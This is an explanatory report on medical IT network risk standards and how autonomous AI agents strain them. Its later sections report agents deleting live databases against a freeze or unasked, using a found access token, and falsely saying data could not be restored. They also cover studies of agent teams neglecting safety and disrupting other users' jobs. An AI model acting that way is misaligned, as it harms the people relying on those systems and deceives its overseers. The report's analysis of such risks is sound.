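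The survey comes from Asimily, a company that sells security products for connected devices. The article describes the sample only as "dozens" and gives no response rate. Asimily has a commercial interest in the result that 43% would first want a complete view of their devices. The finding about ownership is somewhat more believable because software alone cannot fix the problem and the Irish replies from nine years earlier agree with it. The article does not mention IEC 80001-1, so it does not show whether hospitals that used the standard had fewer of these problems.

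### Abstract wording or lack of obligation

One explanation for the poor uptake is that the standard is too abstract. Before revising it, the responsible committee collected lessons from a large US healthcare organization, an Austrian cancer unit and an Australian health service that had tried to implement it. *Revising IEC 80001-1* (MacMahon, Cooper and McCaffery, 2018) reports that these organizations found the standard too complex, with no method for adapting it to their needs and no guidance on introducing it in stages. They needed the supporting guides, but often did not know about them or found them not detailed enough.

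Critics also say that compliance is hard to verify. The Johner Institute points out that the 2021 edition's chapter of principles contains no checkable requirements. Richter and Ammenwerth add that the standard has no specific method for assessing whether risk management had its intended effect. A hospital could therefore complete the paperwork without learning whether its alarms arrive on time.

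The same feedback also supports the opposing view, that better wording would achieve little while adoption is voluntary and costs money. Top managers saw no return on the investment, and the benefit to patients seemed abstract because nobody had quantified it. Hospitals that had already lost records or suffered a computer virus were more likely to act, even though they had the same abstract text as everyone else, so motivation evidently mattered apart from the wording.

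AAMI, a US association for medical technology, tried to persuade senior executives directly in its paper *Health IT Risk Management*. The paper describes the series as voluntary consensus standards and argues that executives should pay attention to the risks. MacMahon and colleagues mention an AAMI paper with figures on the return from adopting the standard, but say it only partly filled the gap.

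The two explanations overlap. Vague requirements take more work to follow because each hospital has to settle the details itself, and a manager who is free to refuse will do so more readily when the work is greater. The Austrian trial cannot separate the two explanations because that hospital had volunteered. The committee decided to model the revision on the process approach in the self-assessment guide, the document that the Irish managers had found difficult.

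If voluntary adoption were the main problem, a legal duty should bring much better results. England is the best available test.

### England's two safety cases

The National Health Service (NHS) in England has two standards for the clinical risks of health IT. DCB0129 applies to the manufacturer, and DCB0160 to the organization that deploys the product. Both date from 2009, before IEC 80001-1. The current versions are from 2018 and also cover medical devices.

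Each party has to produce a safety case, which is evidence that it has identified and reduced the clinical risks. The manufacturer writes one for the product and can give it to every customer. Each hospital then writes its own, because the risks depend on how and where it uses the product. A clinical safety officer, a clinician with training in digital safety, has to carry out the assessments. IEC 80001-1 divides responsibility in much the same way, but under this system every deployment should produce two documents that an outsider can ask to see.

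#### How many hospitals complied

For *Digital Health Technology Compliance With Clinical Safety Standards*, Oskrochi, Roy-Highley and colleagues sent freedom of information requests to 239 NHS organizations in early 2025, and 204 responded. Of these, 178 gave a count of their digital tools, which came to 14,747 deployments in total. A product in use at ten hospitals counts as ten deployments, since each hospital needs its own safety case.

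| Safety cases on record | Share of deployments |
|---|---|
| Both | 17.3% |
| Manufacturer's only | 8.7% |
| Deploying organization's only | 4.6% |
| Neither | 70.1% |

The shares add up to slightly more than 100% because some organizations didn't answer every question. At the typical hospital trust (an NHS body that runs hospitals or other services), about a quarter of the tools had both documents.

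About three quarters of deployments had no manufacturer's document on record, although supplying a copy should take little effort. Some manufacturers may have written one that the hospital never requested or filed. One organization said it did not ask for the document when buying because suppliers "should provide this by default", and it did not record whether they had. A hospital without the document lacks information that it is entitled to and needs for its own assessment.

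Organizations also disagreed about what the rules covered. One trust counted only its five core record systems. Reported totals ranged from three digital tools to 1,115. Another respondent reviewed old systems only after a serious incident or during further development. Counting too few tools makes an organization's compliance look better, so actual compliance may be worse than the table shows.

Thirteen organizations reported both documents for every tool, including one with 50 tools, so full compliance is possible at a moderate scale. Oskrochi and colleagues counted documents without judging their quality, and they warn that some safety cases are lightly edited templates or copies from another organization. A tool that lacks a document is not necessarily dangerous. Two of the four researchers earn money from clinical safety services and would benefit from stricter enforcement, but the counts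 came from the NHS organizations.

#### Why compliance was low

An August 2026 press release from BMJ Group, *Due to lack of safety architecture to support envisaged digital transformation*, describes a follow-up by the same team. They found four causes that reinforced each other: staff did not understand the standards well, oversight was immature, assurance processes did not work, and organizations treated the safety officer's role as an addition to another job.

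Trusts averaged 1.3 full-time safety officers and about 107 digital tools, so each full-time officer would have to cover roughly 80 tools. These figures overstate capacity because safety officers usually had other duties. Eleven organizations gave the role to a senior leader such as the chief nurse. The follow-up relied on brief written comments, which the researchers could not explore in interviews.

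Officers had raised similar problems a year earlier. Digital Health's *Digital clinical safety in the UK* reports that in a 2024 survey they complained of poor understanding, too little capacity and weak support from senior leaders. Digital Health Networks sponsored the article, and its own council of safety officers ran the survey. Training is also short, at 9 to 12 hours according to Oskrochi and colleagues, and much of it is online and self-directed.

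#### How binding the duty was

The English legal duty was weaker than it looked, so these results may not show that legal duties make little difference. NHS England's *Complying with NHS Digital clinical risk management standards* tells developers that the work is "legally required". The background document for NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* says more precisely that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the current versions, which broadly means that they must consider them and have a good reason for doing something else. Nobody routinely monitored or enforced this duty.

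England therefore tested a weak duty without inspections. The results are evidence that making a standard mandatory on paper is not enough, but they do not show what a strict duty would achieve. Compliance also varied widely between trusts. The middle half had both documents for between 8% and 50% of their tools. Since the law was the same for all trusts, the differences must come from something local, such as staff, records or management.

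The duty had some effect. According to NHS England, organizations have trained thousands of safety officers over 15 years, but there is no sign of similar training for the risk manager's role in IEC 80001-1.

### The revision of the English standards

NHS England began a review of the digital clinical safety standards in December 2024, as Digital Health's *NHS England launches digital clinical safety standards review* reported. It held 11 focus groups with manufacturers, care providers and safety officers between January and July 2025. Every group wanted the standards to stay mandatory and thought voluntary compliance would not be enough. They also asked for stronger tracking of compliance and clearer consequences for ignoring the rules. Many participants already worked with the standards, so the groups' agreement is less surprising than it might seem.

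Parliament has since provided stronger powers to make information standards mandatory, for health and care bodies from July 2025 and for IT providers from February 2026. The 2018 versions keep the weaker wording, but NHS England says future revisions are likely to use the new powers. It held a public consultation from 29 June to 11 September 2026 and plans to publish a response before revising the standards.

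Two of the consultation questions concern risks on shared infrastructure. One is whether the standards should cover integration with other companies' systems, and the other is whether they should cover organizations' accountability for risks that can transfer between systems. The focus groups had identified complex interactions between systems as a gap.

In the fictional hospital's late-alarm case, the present standards would require the monitor manufacturer to write one safety case and the hospital to write the other. Neither standard has an obvious place for the network provider, which did not make or deploy the monitors. The standards apply to products that provide electronic information for health and care, and ordinary Wi-Fi equipment probably does not qualify. The hospital could cover the Wi-Fi in its own safety case, but it would still need the provider to report changes. The new powers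 over IT providers might help, depending on whether the revised standards count a network contractor as an IT provider.

### Which parts failed and which worked

Top management often neglected its duties under IEC 80001-1, mainly because they were not legally binding. Executives who ignored the standard faced no consequences until something went wrong, and hospitals tended to act only after an incident. England's experience suggests that legal duties also need to be backed by inspection. Oskrochi and colleagues argue for external accountability and a central database of manufacturers' safety cases. In their follow-up, they propose the Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services in England, as the regulator. Until such oversight exists, a hospital can use its power as a buyer by refusing to connect a product until the manufacturer provides the documents.

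A lack of skill better explains why hospitals had trouble with the risk analysis itself. In the committee's case studies, IT managers lacked basic knowledge of risk management, and many did not realise how much patient care depended on the network. Biomedical engineers had trouble with complex networking. Even if a law forced both groups to sign the same form, they would still need training and time to understand it.

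Information exchange failed because hospitals often did not know what to ask for and suppliers faced little pressure to offer it. There is less evidence about responsibility agreements. None of this research tests whether signing one changes how suppliers behave, so the argument for them is based on the gaps they are meant to close.

The step-by-step risk analysis worked when a hospital applied it to a limited project and brought the right people together. Concrete instructions also helped, in both the Irish spreadsheet and the Austrian catalogue. Anyone drawing up an arrangement should therefore start with one clinical system, write tasks people can tick off, and allow enough working hours for the people responsible to do them.

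## What changes when an AI agent makes the changes

IEC 80001-1 is written for a routine in which someone proposes a change, the risk manager's team assesses it, suppliers provide documents about their products, and every party has accepted its duties. This routine depends on five assumptions. Ordinary automation scripts, whose commands an engineer writes in advance, fit most of them reasonably well, but AI agents do not.

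| Assumption | Ordinary script | AI agent that acts alone |
|---|---|---|
| A person proposes each change | Intact, because an engineer chose the commands | Broken |
| Changes are few enough to assess | Intact if one assessment covers each type of change | Strained |
| The supplier can describe how its product behaves | Intact, apart from bugs | Strained |
| The product stays the same until a notified update | Intact if the customer controls the version | Broken, unless a contract fixes the model and instructions |
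| The parties are known in advance | Intact | Strained |

Several incidents in 2025 and 2026 show how these assumptions fail. None of those below involved a hospital network, and there are no reports of injuries.

### Three incidents on live systems

In July 2025, the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing a coding agent from Replit, a company that hosts software projects. Lemkin had declared a freeze on all changes, but the agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives (Fortune, 2025). The agent then wrongly told him that restoring the data would not work, and he recovered it by hand. The details come mostly from Lemkin's posts, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion and called it "unacceptable". Replit began separating test databases from live ones automatically, and Masad promised a refund and an investigation, according to NDTV.

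A 13-hour outage at AWS in December 2025 involved Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* reports that the Financial Times spoke to four unnamed people about it. One said that engineers had let the agent fix a problem "without intervention", and that the result was "entirely foreseeable". Kiro's solution was to "delete and re-create the environment", according to CRN's *AWS Outage Was 'Not AI' Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

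Amazon blamed the outage, which affected one cost-reporting service in one of 39 regions, on "user error", specifically a misconfigured role that gave too much access. It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It also told CRN that AI's involvement was a coincidence and that Kiro, the AI agent, normally requests authorization. Amazon's explanation is compatible with the agent having chosen to delete the environment, since the role could have made that deletion possible. An engineer with the same access could also have deleted the environment, but would probably have hesitated to do so to fix a fault.

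The third case, in April 2026, involved PocketOS, which supplies software to car rental businesses and kept its database with the hosting company Railway. An agent working for PocketOS found an access token (a digital key) on a user's computer and, without being asked, used it to delete the database. According to Railway's account, in Abdelwahab's post *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, the agent treated deletion as a step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway's website already delayed deletions by 48 hours, but its interface for programs carried them out at once. Railway recovered the data and extended the delay to that interface. Tom's Hardware read the post as admitting "some culpability".

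| | Replit | Kiro | PocketOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gave access? | Replit, whose platform let the agent reach live data | Amazon, through the misconfigured role | PocketOS, with a token broader than the work required, partly because Railway had not made it obvious which type to choose |
| Who approved the action? | Nobody, and Lemkin had forbidden changes | Disputed | Nobody |
| Who could have stopped it? | Replit, by separating test and live data | Amazon, with narrower access or a second reviewer | Railway, with a delay, or PocketOS, with a narrower token |
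| Who accepted blame? | Replit's chief executive | Amazon blamed the user, meaning its own staff | Railway, in part |

The companies' fixes are more useful to an infrastructure owner than their explanations, because the fixes work even if the agent makes the same bad choice again. Replit separated its databases, Amazon made peer review mandatory for access to live systems, and Railway delayed deletions.

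### A person proposes each change

Under the medical standard, a proposal gives other people a chance to object. An engineer who asks to change the Wi-Fi's priority rule may hear from the risk manager that alarms use the top queue. An agent can devise a change and carry it out within a minute, so nobody receives a proposal. In the fictional hospital, the network provider had asked only for good video calls, and the agent decided by itself to change the priority rule.

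An engineer who writes a script to restart failed access points has already proposed the restart, even if the script, like an agent, runs at three in the morning with nobody watching. The hospital can read the commands and ask which devices they affect. Scripts can still cause outages, and Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools* notes that Amazon blamed a different AWS outage on a bug in its automation software. But people can assess a script before it runs and find the faulty line afterwards.

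Requiring a person to approve each change partly restores this assumption. Tomás (2026) reports in *Deutsche Telekom expands agentic AI from RAN to network-wide automation* that Deutsche Telekom is extending agents across its network while keeping human approval for critical changes. Someone then has to recognise which changes are critical. The edit that delayed the alarms would have looked like routine tuning to anyone who did not know what else was in the queue. Approval has other limits when people review hundreds of similar requests.

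### Changes are few enough to assess

If the fictional hospital spent one hour assessing each of the agent's 300 daily changes, it would need about 38 people working eight-hour days. The average NHS trust has little more than one full-time safety officer.

The 2010 standard partly addresses this with change permits, each of which covers any number of changes of a specified type. A permit suits a script that restarts access points 300 times, because every restart is the same type of change. An agent's 300 changes could be of 40 types, some of which nobody had thought of when writing the permits. Permits can still work if the infrastructure owner uses technical controls to restrict the agent to the listed types, but this makes the agent less flexible, and flexibility is much of what the network provider paid for.

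The volume of changes is also a problem when AI only proposes them and people make them. *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that AI models now find software flaws so quickly that Microsoft's monthly update in October 2026 fixed about 1,400, up from about 170 a year earlier. In *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026), Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance says that staff do not always have time to test updates fully, because attackers can exploit known flaws in the meantime.

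Some officials linked this large number of patches to outages at US banks and the National Security Agency (NSA) in November 2026, but the evidence is weak. Stanciuc's account relies on a newspaper report with three unnamed sources. Crosscheck's *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?* (2026) found that explanations from the aviation regulator, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict it. IANS's *US Senator says recent outages show no sign of cyberattack so far* (2026) reported that the NSA attributed its trouble to routine maintenance. In *Why the internet suddenly broke all at once*, Walker (2026) considers the outages probably unconnected.

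The growth in patches is a problem for reviewers whatever caused those outages. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, told Forlini that the person approving a patch "sees a recommendation, not the systems it touches". A reviewer at the fictional network provider would have been in the same position.

### The supplier can describe how its product behaves

A monitor's maker can state how much network delay the device tolerates, and a hospital can test whether that is true. An agent's supplier can similarly list the tools the agent can use, the settings it can reach and the commands it cannot run. But the supplier cannot list what the agent will do with that access, because the agent's choices depend on its goal and on what it finds in the network's data.

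Descriptions of an agent's conduct are therefore less reliable than descriptions of its access. Amazon said Kiro requests authorization, but the Financial Times' sources said it had acted without intervention. At Replit, the freeze was only a verbal instruction, and the agent could still delete the database because no technical control on the platform prevented it. A hospital told in writing that an agent "will not alter clinical traffic" should ask whether the network enforces this limit or the model has only been instructed to follow it.

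An agent's account of its own actions is also poor evidence. When Lemkin asked what had happened, Replit's agent produced a statement that it had panicked. A model generates such text in the same way as its other output, so the statement may not describe what led to the deletion. An inquiry would do better to rely on records that the network equipment makes independently of the agent.

### The product stays the same until a notified update

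A monitor's firmware has a version number, and the manufacturer can warn the hospital before changing it. An agent combines a model with instructions, tools and often stored notes from earlier jobs, and a change to any of these can alter what the agent does.

In the fictional hospital, the AI laboratory might replace its model with a newer one. A warning would have to pass from the laboratory to the software firm, the network provider and then the hospital, but the laboratory and the software firm do not know that monitors are involved. Model developers commonly sell fixed versions, so a contract can require one, along with enough notice to test its replacement. This restores the assumption until the developer withdraws the old version.

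Changes to an agent's instructions are easier to overlook. Suppose a technician at the network provider adds a line telling the agent to treat complaints about video calls as urgent. This could affect the alarms more than many firmware updates would, even though no supplier has released an update. An agreement should count edits to an agent's instructions, tools and stored notes as product changes. This matters less for scripts, because anyone can compare two versions line by line and see what the new one will do differently.

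### The parties are known in advance

A responsibility agreement works only if all the parties know their duties and accept them. Listing the software firm and the AI laboratory as parties would be simple enough, though they might refuse to sign. Parties that nobody expected are harder to deal with.

Railway had not arranged for PocketOS's agent to use its deletion command, but the agent presented a valid token, and Railway's system treated the request like one from an ordinary script. Unlike a script, which does only what its author specified, an agent may try any token it finds. The car rental businesses were even further removed, since they relied on a database at a company they may never have heard of.

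People who are party to none of the agreements can also lose out. The Australian government's cyber security agency (ASD, 2026) described an AI assistant that altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and could not undo this. The assistant's user had not explicitly approved the removal, and the other customer had no say in it.

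A patient on a monitored ward is in much the same position as that customer. An agreement lists who should be able to change the network, but who can change it depends on who holds working passwords and tokens. The hospital needs to compare the list with the passwords and tokens in circulation, including tokens held by device makers' service staff and by contractors whose work has ended.

### Several agents on one system

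The fictional hospital has one agent, but hospitals could soon have one contractor's agent tuning the Wi-Fi while another's closes firewall ports. Two 2026 studies tested what happens when agents work side by side.

#### Agents that share a task

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agents that act carefully alone also do so in a team. In one task, agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between the safety target and the budget. The researchers compared one agent doing the whole job with a team of nine, in which a project manager divided the work among eight programmers. They ran most arrangements about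 30 times on each of five Anthropic models.

With Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, teams caught a 59 percentage point lower share of sepsis cases than the single agent did, missing about 16 or 17 more of the 28 patients with sepsis. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 or less for the remaining two. In a second task, keeping misinformation out of news recommendations, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. A supplier's tests on a single agent may therefore reveal little about a team, and a new model that passes the old tests may still make a team less safe.

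Much of the gap on the sepsis task came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of group members to leave a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to run the finished program on real data, to notice harm, and to try to fix the harm they did notice. These three behaviours statistically accounted for 84% of the gap. The link was weaker for news recommendations, where it was consistent for only one model.

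Having the agents review each other's work did not reliably help, nor did telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety. Naming one programmer as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and able to edit any part of it, worked better. This raised the share of sepsis cases caught by 26 points over the ordinary team. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points and was the most reliable arrangement across models, while the lead alone had uneven results on two of them.

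The lead could see the whole system and correct it. In the fictional hospital, the provider could change the priority rule without knowing about the alarms, while the monitor maker knew what the alarms needed but could not change the rule. The comparison is limited because Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, and the agents were writing software and consulting proposals, not running a network.

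#### Agents that share a resource

Agents on shared infrastructure often serve different customers with different aims. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) simulated this in 77 scenarios across four settings: a computing budget, a queue for software releases, a clinic's calendar, and group orders and bookings. It compared one coordinator serving every user with teams where each user had their own agent, usually running each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

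Teams did worse than the coordinator in every setting. On the computing budget, teams of Claude Opus 5 agents that could message each other achieved 30% of the best possible result, while the coordinator achieved 64%. Larger teams were more passive. With GPT-5.6-sol, 82% of agents took some action in teams of four, but only 25% did in teams of sixteen.

Agents running on the GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent about four to seven times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher overall. An infrastructure owner that judges agents only by total performance could therefore reward them for taking capacity from others, the way the fictional hospital's agent took it from alarms to improve video calls.

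In the clinic, agents had to find same-day appointments for urgent patients when the calendar was full. When the medical facts were spread over several calls, Opus 5 teams succeeded for 70% of patients and the coordinator for 85%. For 80% of the patients the teams missed, at least one agent had all the relevant facts by the end. The teams did much better when every agent had instructions to book urgent patients the same day and to act on what it learned from other callers. This suggests that a responsibility agreement should cover both sharing information and what the recipient must do with it.

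No single remedy worked everywhere. Adding a lead helped with the computing budget at every team size but made almost no difference to group bookings when only the lead could check out. In those bookings, agents often committed to an order before reading messages that had already arrived. When a technical block prevented checkout until the agent had read them, 73% of previously failed Opus 5 runs succeeded, compared with 46% when the runs were just repeated. The equivalent on a hospital network would be to block a configuration change until the agent has processed any pending notices from the medical-technology department.

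These were simulations, and language models helped write the scenarios and judged whether agents had consented to interference. A single coordinator is also an unrealistic standard for most hospitals, because they cannot make all their contractors use the same agent. They can more easily appoint a lead agent, provided their contracts require every contractor's agent to follow it.

### Whether anyone is responsible for an agent's choice

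Some philosophers think the problem is more fundamental than missing clauses in an agreement. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they have enough control over it, including the ability to predict what it will do. A machine that learns while it operates can develop behaviour that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. Blaming either of them would then be unjust, and the machine itself cannot bear blame. Matthias thought giving up such machines was unrealistic, so society would have to face this gap in responsibility.

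If Matthias is right, an inquiry into an agent's change could find that nobody was at fault. Infrastructure owners would then have to either assign responsibility in advance, regardless of fault, or keep agents away from anything patients depend on.

The argument depends on a stricter standard of foresight than managing a risk requires. The fictional network provider could have foreseen that an agent with control over traffic priorities might one day lower the priority of something important, even though it could not have predicted the specific edit that night. Hospitals similarly prevent infections without knowing which patients would otherwise have caught them. The argument also applies only partly to many current agents, whose choices are hard to predict but whose underlying models often do not learn during use.

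Madeleine Clare Elish was more concerned that blame would fall on the wrong person. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) examines accidents including the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 and the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Blame tended to fall on the human operators, who had only limited control over the automated systems. Elish argued that just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, the nearest human absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the organizations behind it.

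Amazon's statement about Kiro partly fits this pattern. The misconfigured role was a real mistake, but the phrase "user error" draws attention to an engineer and away from the company that allowed one person's settings to expose a live service. Forlini raises similar questions about patching, such as whether the AI tools overstated the danger and whether managers rushed their teams.

In the fictional hospital, the likely scapegoat is the technician who reviewed the agent's priority changes for four weeks and approved them all. An agreement mostly settles whom to blame unless each person it names can see which systems depend on a setting, has time to check, and may refuse a change. Anyone judging an agreement can look for these three conditions in advance.

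A common reply to Matthias is that people who choose to deploy a machine remain responsible for it. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that whether a responsibility gap appears depends on human choices rather than on the technology's complexity. People who release a machine they cannot predict have chosen to take that risk.

The incidents of 2025 and 2026 support this reply, because precautions were available that did not require anyone to predict what an agent would do. Replit could have separated its databases before July 2025, Amazon could have required a second reviewer, and Railway already delayed deletions on its website.

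Johnson's reply is less helpful when many organizations share the choice. In the fictional hospital, four organizations made decisions that put the agent in charge of the Wi-Fi, and each could blame the others. The reply establishes that people are responsible, but it doesn't identify which of them should have acted. An infrastructure owner needs that answer before the agent starts work. A useful first step is to record who granted the agent each permission and what that person knew at the time about the systems that depend on the infrastructure.

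## Naming an owner for each risk

An AI agent on shared Wi-Fi creates several risks, and no single party can prevent all of them. The fictional network provider can stop its agent from editing a priority rule, but only the manufacturer can fix a monitor that fails to reconnect after a dropout. Listing the risks and choosing one owner for each therefore makes more sense than asking who owns the agent.

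Each risk could be assigned to the model developer, agent supplier, agent operator, infrastructure owner, device maker or dependent party. In the hospital case, the first three are the AI laboratory, the software firm and the network provider, and the device maker is the monitor manufacturer. The hospital is both the infrastructure owner and the dependent party, because it owns the network and depends on settings that the provider can change.

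A risk owner normally accepts the residual risk too, but hospital management still decides when that risk falls on patients.

### Three rules for choosing an owner

The simplest rule is that whoever controls a change owns its risks. The law treats human agents similarly. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) explains that whether people are liable for wrongs their agent commits depends on how much control they have over the agent's behaviour.

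With AI agents, it is harder to say who has control. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, distinguish choosing a goal, which only the human user does, from choosing how to reach it, which the user leaves to the agent. Read literally, the control rule would make the fictional hospital's agent the owner, because it chose to edit the priority rule, but software cannot be held responsible. *Governing AI Agents* also warns that companies could use the agent's autonomy as an excuse. The rule works better if control means the power to limit what the agent can access. The network provider has that power because it granted the agent access, and the hospital has it because it can forbid changes to its network.

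A second approach is to choose as owner whoever knows most about the hazard. For a late alarm, the manufacturer knows how long a monitor waits before retrying, and the hospital knows which wards rely on the alarms. But the manufacturer cannot edit the priority rule, and the hospital has handed that job to a contractor.

Reed and colleagues describe a similar split in the AI supply chain. Developers know how their models tend to fail but not how customers will use them. The firms that adapt a model for a particular use are often smaller and less technically capable than its developer. Users understand their own circumstances best but may never hear about problems a developer has already found. Reed and colleagues cite Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor's argument that it makes sense to hold an organization accountable only when it has knowledge and control at the same time. When infrastructure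 is shared, often no organization has both at the start.

The last rule comes from the economics of accident law and picks the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972) proposed that a court ask only who was in the best position to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. The court then does not have to calculate whether a precaution was worthwhile. *Delegation Rights* (2026), an economic analysis of AI agents that act for account holders on other companies' platforms, favours choosing the party "best positioned to prevent, monitor, or control" a risk. Both works address who should pay for harm, but the same reasoning can help decide who should take precautions.

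The following invented figures show what each party in the hospital case could do about late alarms.

| Party | Precaution | Working days |
|---|---|---|
| AI laboratory | Train the model to check who else uses a setting before changing it | Thousands, with an uncertain result |
| Software firm | Let customers mark settings that the agent cannot edit | 100, shared among all customers |
| Network provider | Remove the agent's access to the rule that protects alarms | 1 |
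| Hospital | Tell the provider which rule that is | ½ |
| Hospital | Build a separate network for monitors | 1,000 |
| Monitor manufacturer | Redesign how monitors resend alarms, and renew their certification | 500 |

The cheapest effective precaution takes a day and a half and needs both parties, because the hospital must tell the network provider about the rule and the provider must then protect it. The cost rule therefore makes the provider the owner, provided the hospital supplies the information. Calabresi and Hirschoff's version arguably favours naming the hospital as owner, because only the hospital can weigh the value of a prompt alarm against the price of a separate network.

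### Where the rules disagree

The table applies the three rules to five risks in the hospital case and suggests an owner for each.

| Risk | Who controls it | Who knows most | Who can prevent it most cheaply | Suggested owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A monitor fails to reconnect after a brief dropout | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer | Manufacturer |
| A priority change delays an alarm | Network provider | Hospital and manufacturer | Network provider, once informed | Network provider |
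| The agent finds and uses a former contractor's token | Network provider and hospital | Hospital, which issued the token | Hospital, by cancelling it | Hospital |
| A new model makes the agent take bolder actions | AI laboratory and software firm | AI laboratory | Software firm, by testing the model before switching | Software firm |
| The Wi-Fi fails and no alarms get through | Network provider | Hospital | Network provider for the failure, hospital for its effect on patients | Network provider and hospital, as two separate risks |

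The rules all give the same owner for the monitor that fails to reconnect, because one company designed it, understands it and can repair it. They give different owners for the delayed alarm, because the provider has the access while the hospital and the manufacturer have the knowledge. A broadly worded risk, such as the Wi-Fi failure, may need to be split, because keeping the Wi-Fi running is a different job from making sure that nurses can hear a bedside alarm when the Wi-Fi stops.

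A practical way to combine the rules is to exclude any party that cannot prevent or limit the harm, then choose whichever remaining party can do so at the lowest cost. Parties that know about the hazard must tell the owner, but knowledge alone never makes a party the owner. Reed and colleagues would consider similar factors (each party's contribution to the risk, knowledge, control and ability to prevent harm) while keeping the regulated user as the main responsible party. A list of factors does not settle a dispute in which they favour different parties, so the order in which they are applied matters.

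The AI laboratory owns none of these five risks because, as *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) explains, a model's developer cannot fully foresee risks that arise only when someone combines the model with particular tools in a particular setting. Some precautions, such as preventing the model from reproducing sensitive training data, work better in the model itself, because otherwise every firm that builds on it would need its own safeguard. The laboratory should own the risks these precautions address and tell its customers about any weakness it cannot remove.

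### What official guidance settles

Governments and standards bodies have published several ways to divide responsibility that an infrastructure owner can build on. They agree that somebody must assign the roles, but most let the organizations involved decide who owns each risk.

#### AI in operational technology

In December 2025, nine security agencies from seven countries, including the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment, such as the pumps in a waterworks. The agencies say that owners and operators must define roles and responsibilities with the maker of the AI system, the equipment supplier, and any integrator or managed service provider.

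This makes the infrastructure owner responsible for starting the discussion, which is useful when each supplier is waiting for another to raise the subject. The owner still has to decide what the roles should be. The agencies also say the whole document is voluntary, so "must" has no legal force. They don't include outside organizations that rely on the infrastructure among the parties to consult, so a water company could follow the advice on roles without speaking to the hospital it supplies.

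According to CISA and its partners, language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments. In the fictional hospital, the agent made a safety decision that nobody had asked for when it moved the alarms to a slower queue. A ban of this kind therefore works only if someone has identified which configuration settings affect safety.

#### The Five Eyes guidance on agents

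Cyber security agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US) published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in May 2026. One risk they describe is that nobody can work out who was accountable for an error. In their example, several agents jointly approve a payment or update a record, and the result is wrong. Each agent handled only part of the decision, and the logs are fragmented, so investigators struggle to find the component or design choice that caused the error. Tools can also act outside the part of the system that the operator monitors.

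The agencies sort their advice by audience. The part on secure design is mainly for developers, and the part on development and testing is for developers and vendors. The parts on deployment and daily operation are for vendors and operators. In the hospital case, the software firm would read the first two parts and the network provider the last two. No part is addressed to a hospital that owns the network but does not run the agent.

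ASD's ACSC, the Australian agency that led the work, and its partners tell organizations to define "legal accountability and risk ownership" in their policies but do not name a default owner. They also recommend using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. The network provider could have classed tuning video calls as low-risk in good faith. The operator should not classify tasks alone, because only the hospital knew enough to correct that classification.

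#### Singapore's framework

Singapore has the clearest default. Under the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from the country's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), organizations that deploy agents remain accountable for what the agents do. Those organizations also decide whether they can tolerate the residual risk. The framework is voluntary, but the organizations remain legally accountable for their agents, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

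IMDA distinguishes between model developers, platform providers, tool providers, the firms that build agent systems, deployers and end users, and notes that one organization can hold several of these roles. Contracts should state each party's obligations, and a deployer that finds gaps should reconsider whether the deployment is within its risk tolerance. If a supplier cannot offer access keys with narrow permissions or records of the agent's actions, the deployer should consider another product or give the agent a more limited task.

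In one case study, the accounting firm PwC Singapore divides responsibility internally for an agent system that drafts reports for its own use. A use-case owner is accountable for responsible use, a technology risk team advises on controls, and specialists review the drafts. The development team watches for changes to the underlying model and manages updates, so users do not have to watch for changes themselves. A faulty draft does much less damage than a late alarm, but a network provider could assign model monitoring and updates in the same way.

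The framework fits the hospital case less well because the network provider is the deployer. The provider would then decide how much risk to patients is tolerable, a decision that IEC 80001-1 leaves to the hospital. The hospital might also count as a deployer, since it hired the provider. An agreement should name who accepts each risk, so that the answer doesn't depend on who counts as the deployer.

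#### Roles in industrial security

IEC 62443 is a series of security standards for industrial control systems. ISAGCA's *Security Lifecycles in the ISA/IEC 62443 Series*, a paper from an industry alliance that promotes the standards, describes security as a responsibility shared by the asset owner, the product supplier and service providers. The asset owner does the first risk assessment, divides the system into security zones and sets the level of security required. The owner is also accountable for the whole control system, according to Control Engineering's *Structure of IEC 62443*.

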